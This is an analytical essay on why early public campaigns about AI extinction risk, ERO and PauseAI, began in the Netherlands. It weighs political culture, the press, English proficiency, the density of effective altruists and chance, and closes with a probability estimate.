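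Growth from seven to 150 in 33 months means numbers doubled roughly every seven and a half months. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, gives a similar doubling time of seven months for British protests. He also says London has consistently had larger protests than any other city. London offers more places to protest, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters there and OpenAI and Anthropic have large offices.

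Politicians have been receptive in the Netherlands, but also in Britain and Germany. The Dutch parliament voted unanimously for a motion on AI safety research. PauseAI UK collected 63 politicians' signatures for an open letter to Google DeepMind and helped to organise a debate in parliament. The German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. The Dutch vote doesn't necessarily show stronger support than the 63 signatures, because backing more research carries little political risk, whereas the British signatories accused a particular company of breaking its safety commitments.

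Press coverage is harder to compare, because ERO counted articles in Dutch newspapers but there is no matching count for other countries. ERO's surveys offer an indirect check. In the latest figures, 19 per cent of respondents in both the Netherlands and Britain were aware of extinction risk from AI. If Dutch newspapers had covered the risk much more heavily than British ones, awareness would probably have been higher in the Netherlands.

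### What the founders started with

The table separates what each campaign had when it began from what it gained later.

| | People | Money | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERO at its start, 2021 | Barten, a LessWrong user and climate activist; one colleague from rationalist circles | The founders' own | A lecture by Anders Sandberg; Toby Ord's estimates of risk |
| ERO later | Academics as co-authors and speakers | Survival and Flourishing Fund; Long-Term Future Fund | Its own surveys and treaty proposal |
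| PauseAI at its start, 2023 | Meindertsma, with no documented membership of a network | Almost none needed | A talk by Nick Bostrom; FLI's letter |
| PauseAI later | Barten on the board; Sophie Wucherer from an effective altruist group in Maastricht | Greg Colbourn and smaller donors | A joint article with Barten |

Sandberg, Ord and Bostrom all worked in Oxford, so both founders took their ideas largely from abroad. Grants or paid staff may explain later growth, but they cannot explain why either founder started. An explanation specific to the Netherlands has to show why someone with these ideas was more likely to act on them in Amsterdam or Utrecht than in London, Berlin or Zurich.

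Britain, Germany, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland make useful comparisons. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* shows where effective altruists lived before either campaign began. The Netherlands was not among the five countries with the most respondents, so its share was at most about 4 per cent, the figure for fifth-placed Canada. The Swedish figure below comes from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*. XR International's *Active locations* (2019) gives the number of Extinction Rebellion groups in each country, which is a crude measure of protest culture because group sizes may vary widely. The language company EF Education First ranks countries by how well people speak English as a foreign language.

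| Country | Share of surveyed effective altruists, 2020 | Extinction Rebellion groups per million people, 2019 | Rank in English, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | at most about 4% | 0.6 | 1 |
| Britain | 14% | 3.1 | native speakers |
| Germany | 7% | 0.5 | 8 |
| Belgium | at most about 4% | 0.2 | 9 |
| Sweden | 1.4% (2019) | 0.7 | 4 |
| Switzerland | at most about 4% | 2.1 | 18 |

English is the only column in which the Netherlands comes out ahead of the other continental countries.

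### Political culture

Small causes have a chance in Dutch politics. A party can enter the 150-seat lower house with enough votes for one seat, about 0.67 per cent of the total. The Party for the Animals entered in 2006. Coalitions govern the country, and ministers usually consult unions, employers and other organised groups before making decisions, a practice the Dutch call the polder model. People with an unusual concern might therefore expect to be heard and think a campaign worthwhile.

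The motion on AI safety research fits this account, since a member of one party filed it and all the others supported it. But both founders began outside parliament. Barten wrote to newspapers, and Meindertsma went to Belgium to protest outside an American company's office. A habit of consultation could even discourage protest, because people who can get a meeting with an official have less reason to protest.

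Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland also have many parties and a tradition of consultation. Swiss citizens can even force a national vote on a constitutional change by collecting 100,000 signatures, so if openness to small causes produced campaigns, one would be more likely in Switzerland than in the Netherlands. Belgium had no national campaign despite having a sympathetic politician. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green in the European Parliament, told PauseAI in early 2026 that she agreed with it but needed more public support.

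Britain and France fit this explanation least well. Their electoral systems make it hard for small parties to win seats, yet London has the largest protests and France has the first PauseAI chapter that can support itself. The explanation could still hold if an open political system helps campaigns start but matters less afterwards, but then the only evidence for it is the start of two campaigns.

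The Netherlands did not have an especially strong protest culture when Barten was moving from climate to AI. In 2019 it had about 0.6 Extinction Rebellion groups per million people, slightly fewer than Sweden and far fewer than Britain or Switzerland. Barten's experience in the movement probably helped him, but a Swiss or British activist could have gained it more easily. The 2019 count is less relevant to Meindertsma, because by 2023 Extinction Rebellion was holding large motorway blockades in The Hague, and anyone who followed the news there had seen what a determined group could do.

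The Dutch, like the Scandinavians, also volunteer a great deal by European standards. This may help explain who kept PauseAI running, but Meindertsma recruited its first members through an online server open to anyone in the world, so he could have found volunteers while living in another country.

### Newspapers, English and Brussels

A small national press is easier to get into. The Netherlands has only a handful of national daily newspapers, so a press officer can soon get to know their opinion editors. ERO placed two op-eds in its first year and said it started in the Netherlands because its founders had personal contacts there. That explanation is the best evidence that conditions in the Netherlands mattered to either campaign, because ERO gave it before anyone had asked why Dutch campaigning came first.

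Barten's contacts explain why he began with Dutch newspapers, but not why campaigning started in the Netherlands rather than another country, since most founders have their contacts at home. A Swedish engineer with the same fears would have known Swedish journalists, and Sweden also has a small national press. Belgian and Swiss newspapers are divided by language, so each market is even smaller. That might make it easier to get an article published, but fewer people would read it. Press freedom doesn't distinguish the countries, since newspapers in all six could print an article about human extinction without fear of the government.

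Fluent English let the founders follow the argument about AI risk, since LessWrong and almost all the early literature are in English. Barten later wrote for TIME. However, the Dutch lead in the English proficiency ranking may be tiny, with Danes, Finns and Swedes directly behind. If language were decisive, public campaigning should have started first in Britain.

*Number of EAs per capita by country* (OscarD, 2024) compares countries using a 2022 survey, which gives some idea of how much English matters. In the discussion that followed, James Herbert of EAN calculated that rich English-speaking countries had 4.03 respondents per million people, while other rich countries had 2.96. The English-speaking figure is about a third higher, which is too small an advantage to make the Netherlands stand out from Sweden or Denmark. Another reader found that income per head predicted most of the differences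 between countries, and all six countries here are rich.

Brussels mattered most in getting PauseAI its first news coverage. In the week of the protest, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was meeting legislators there and Sam Altman was touring Europe, Volpicelli reported. Journalists already writing about AI could use a protest by five people with placards, which might have gone unnoticed in Utrecht. But nearness to Brussels seems a weak explanation for why campaigning started in the Netherlands. Trains reach Brussels faster from Paris, Cologne and London than from Utrecht, and any effect of nearness should be strongest in Belgium itself. Belgian volunteers founded a national PauseAI chapter only in 2026, nearly three years after the Dutch protest, following a training conference that brought about 80 organisers to Brussels.

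### Cheap legal forms

Dutch law makes it simple to start a foundation, or *stichting*. One person can set one up without members or minimum capital. The main cost is the notary's fee, which is several hundred euros.

A foundation suited ERO, a small group that wanted to sign op-eds and eventually apply for grants. It gave ERO a formal name and a board at a price the founders could pay themselves. PauseAI had no legal entity for its first nine months, during which it protested in several countries, so Meindertsma's decision to start it cannot have depended on the foundation form. The tax-free volunteer stipend became relevant only in 2024.

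Setting up an organisation is even easier in some other countries. A Swiss association exists once its members adopt written statutes, with no notary and usually no registration. Swedish non-profit associations don't have to register either. If low legal costs led people to start campaigns, both countries should have had one at least as early as the Netherlands, but no Swiss or Swedish campaign of this kind is known from before May 2023. Paperwork can stop a campaign that is about to begin, but saving a few hundred euros is unlikely to motivate people to spend years campaigning about extinction.

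### A dense network or a distant one

The Netherlands was not among the five countries that Rethink Priorities found had the most effective altruists per head in 2019, which were New Zealand, Norway, Australia, Britain and Switzerland. Its organised community was also very small when ERO began, since EAN counted only two local groups at the end of 2021. This matters because more people hear about AI risk, and a founder can find colleagues more easily, where many effective altruists live close together.

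In 2018, more Dutch effective altruists chose AI than global poverty as their top cause, but the same was true in Switzerland, France and the Czech Republic. British effective altruists were less likely than German or American ones to choose AI that year. This may have made a British campaign less likely, but Britain had so many more effective altruists than the Netherlands that it probably still had more people worried about AI.

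By 2024 the Dutch community was large for the country's size. It supplied 5.8 per cent of survey respondents worldwide, the fourth-largest share. At a conference in London that year, Herbert counted 675 people from Britain, 214 from the United States, 95 from Germany and 61 from the Netherlands. The Netherlands therefore had about 3.4 attendees per million people and Germany 1.1, although the short journey to London probably raised the Dutch figure. ERO was already three years old by then, whereas PauseAI began while the community was growing. A dense network therefore explains PauseAI's timing better than ERO's, but no document connects Meindertsma to any of the new groups.

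The density of effective altruists in a country may have little bearing on whether public campaigning starts there early. Estonia was the clear outlier in OscarD's comparison, with far more effective altruists per head than its income would suggest, yet it isn't known for an early campaign about AI. One reader suggested that the Estonian donor Jaan Tallinn was part of the reason for the country's lead. A former organiser replied that, as far as he knew, Tallinn had not given significant sums to the local community. Richard Annilo, whom that organiser credited with much of the success, attributed it to luck. He said a small country happened to get a few active organisers early on, and they persuaded members to fill in the survey.

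Distance from the movement's centres may explain the start of public campaigning better than the density of effective altruists does. In a 2020 survey reported by Rethink Priorities, 16 per cent of British respondents worked for an effective altruist non-profit, and more than 28 per cent did or had done so. Someone in London or Oxford who became worried about AI could look for a job at an existing organisation, and would also meet people who thought public campaigns unwise. A Dutch engineer could read everything those organisations wrote but had few nearby to join, and so was more likely to start one.

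Barten's history partly fits this account. Seven months before he started ERO, he was preparing an application to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The outcome of the application is unclear, but a research job in Oxford could easily have taken the time he gave to ERO. Meindertsma fits less well, since he already had work and there is no sign that he looked for a post in AI safety. Distance from the jobs in Oxford and London may explain why an early campaign began outside Britain, but not why it began in the Netherlands rather than Germany or Sweden, which were also some distance away.

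### Chance

Each campaign began because one man decided to act. Barten did so after attending a lecture, and Meindertsma after becoming frightened when GPT-4 came out. The Dutch location was chance in the sense that the causes of these decisions were mostly personal and could just as easily have affected someone in Stockholm or Zurich.

Small countries often have extreme rates by chance. In the discussion of Estonia, Stefan Schubert recalled an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about kidney cancer in the United States. The counties with the lowest and highest rates are both mostly rural, because few people live in them and one or two cases change the rate a lot. Two founders among 17 million Dutch people amount to 0.12 per million. If one of them had moved to Berlin for work, the Dutch rate would have been half as high, and that founder would have counted toward Germany's rate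 instead.

PauseAI's leaders describe the early growth of its chapters in much the same way. Some groups depended on one or two volunteers and ended when those people became busy or moved away. People in other countries may also have tried to start campaigns in 2021 or 2022 and given up after a month. Only the founders who persisted are visible now, so the Dutch may have been luckier in keeping campaigns going than in starting them.

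Later events also favour chance as the explanation. By 13 May 2024, a year after PauseAI began, people were protesting in 13 countries, including Brazil, Norway and Australia. Small protests were evidently possible in many places once somebody had shown how to hold one. The strongest chapters grew up in Britain, France and Germany. Those countries' larger populations account for part of the change, but if the Netherlands had been unusually well suited to campaigning, one would expect it to have kept some of its lead.

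### How surprising are two Dutch campaigns?

If the founders of public campaigns were spread across countries in the same proportions as effective altruists, a Dutch share of 4 per cent would give the first campaign a 1 in 25 chance of starting in the Netherlands. The chance that two independent campaigns would both start there would be 1 in 625 (0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016).

The result depends heavily on the Dutch share used. Four per cent is roughly the highest figure that the 2020 survey allows. With 2 per cent, the chance of two Dutch campaigns falls to 1 in 2,500, and with the 2024 figure of 5.8 per cent it rises to about 1 in 300. Effective altruists may also be the wrong group to count, since Meindertsma was not known to be one. If founders came only from the six countries compared here, in proportion to population, the chance that the first campaign would be Dutch would be about 9 per cent.

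The two campaigns were probably not independent, which makes the figure of one in 625 weaker evidence for a national cause. Barten's joint article with Meindertsma and his later seat on PauseAI's board came too late to explain the group's founding, but they helped it become known, which made it more likely to be counted. ERO's articles may also have made the subject more familiar to the people around Meindertsma, though he has not said so.

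Let p be a country's share of effective altruists, and let q be the chance that its first campaign leads, in one of these ways, to a second well-known campaign in the same country. Otherwise the second one arises at random, as before. The chance that a given country has both is then

p × [q + (1 − q) × p].

With p at 4 per cent and q at 50 per cent, this comes to 0.04 × 0.52 = 0.0208, or about 1 in 48. The 50 per cent is invented, but even with q at 10 per cent, the chance is 1 in 184, more than three times the figure for independent campaigns.

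The other problem is that people ask about the Netherlands only because campaigning began there. If two early campaigns had started in Norway, people would have asked the same question about Norway, and someone would have pointed to the country's English proficiency, volunteering and coalitions. The fairer calculation is therefore the chance that two early campaigns would start in any country small enough for this to seem surprising.

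In 2020, 31 per cent of respondents were in countries outside the top five. Suppose, for illustration, that the Netherlands had 4 percentage points of that share and each of the other countries had 2.

| | Netherlands | Any one country outside the top five |
|---|---|---|
| First campaign starts there | 4% | 31% |
| Both start there, independent | 0.16% | 0.7% |
| Both start there, q = 50% | 2.1% | 16% |

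The figure has risen from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 6. The invented split hardly affects this result, because almost all of the 16 per cent comes from multiplying 31 per cent by one half. But the result depends heavily on q. For someone who thinks the campaigns were unrelated, the middle row applies, and the coincidence there is still striking.

The same model gives a rough estimate of how strongly the two campaigns suggest that Dutch conditions mattered. If those conditions made each effective altruist in the Netherlands five times as likely to found a campaign as one elsewhere, the country would have a 17 per cent chance of producing the first one (20 parts out of 116) instead of 4 per cent. A Dutch first campaign therefore favours this hypothesis over one in which Dutch conditions made no difference by a factor of about 4.3. A second, independent Dutch campaign would raise the factor to 18.6.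 With q at 50 per cent, it rises only to about 4.9, because a linked second campaign would have been likely wherever the first one began.

If the starting probability that Dutch conditions mattered this much were 10 per cent, it would rise to 67 per cent if the campaigns were independent and to 35 per cent if they were linked. But 10 per cent is high for a country nobody had singled out. If it is instead the chance that any one of about 15 smaller countries was so favourable, the Netherlands' share is less than 1 per cent, and the linked campaigns raise that only to about 3 per cent. Good English and a small press could justify a somewhat higher starting probability for the Netherlands, but also for Sweden.
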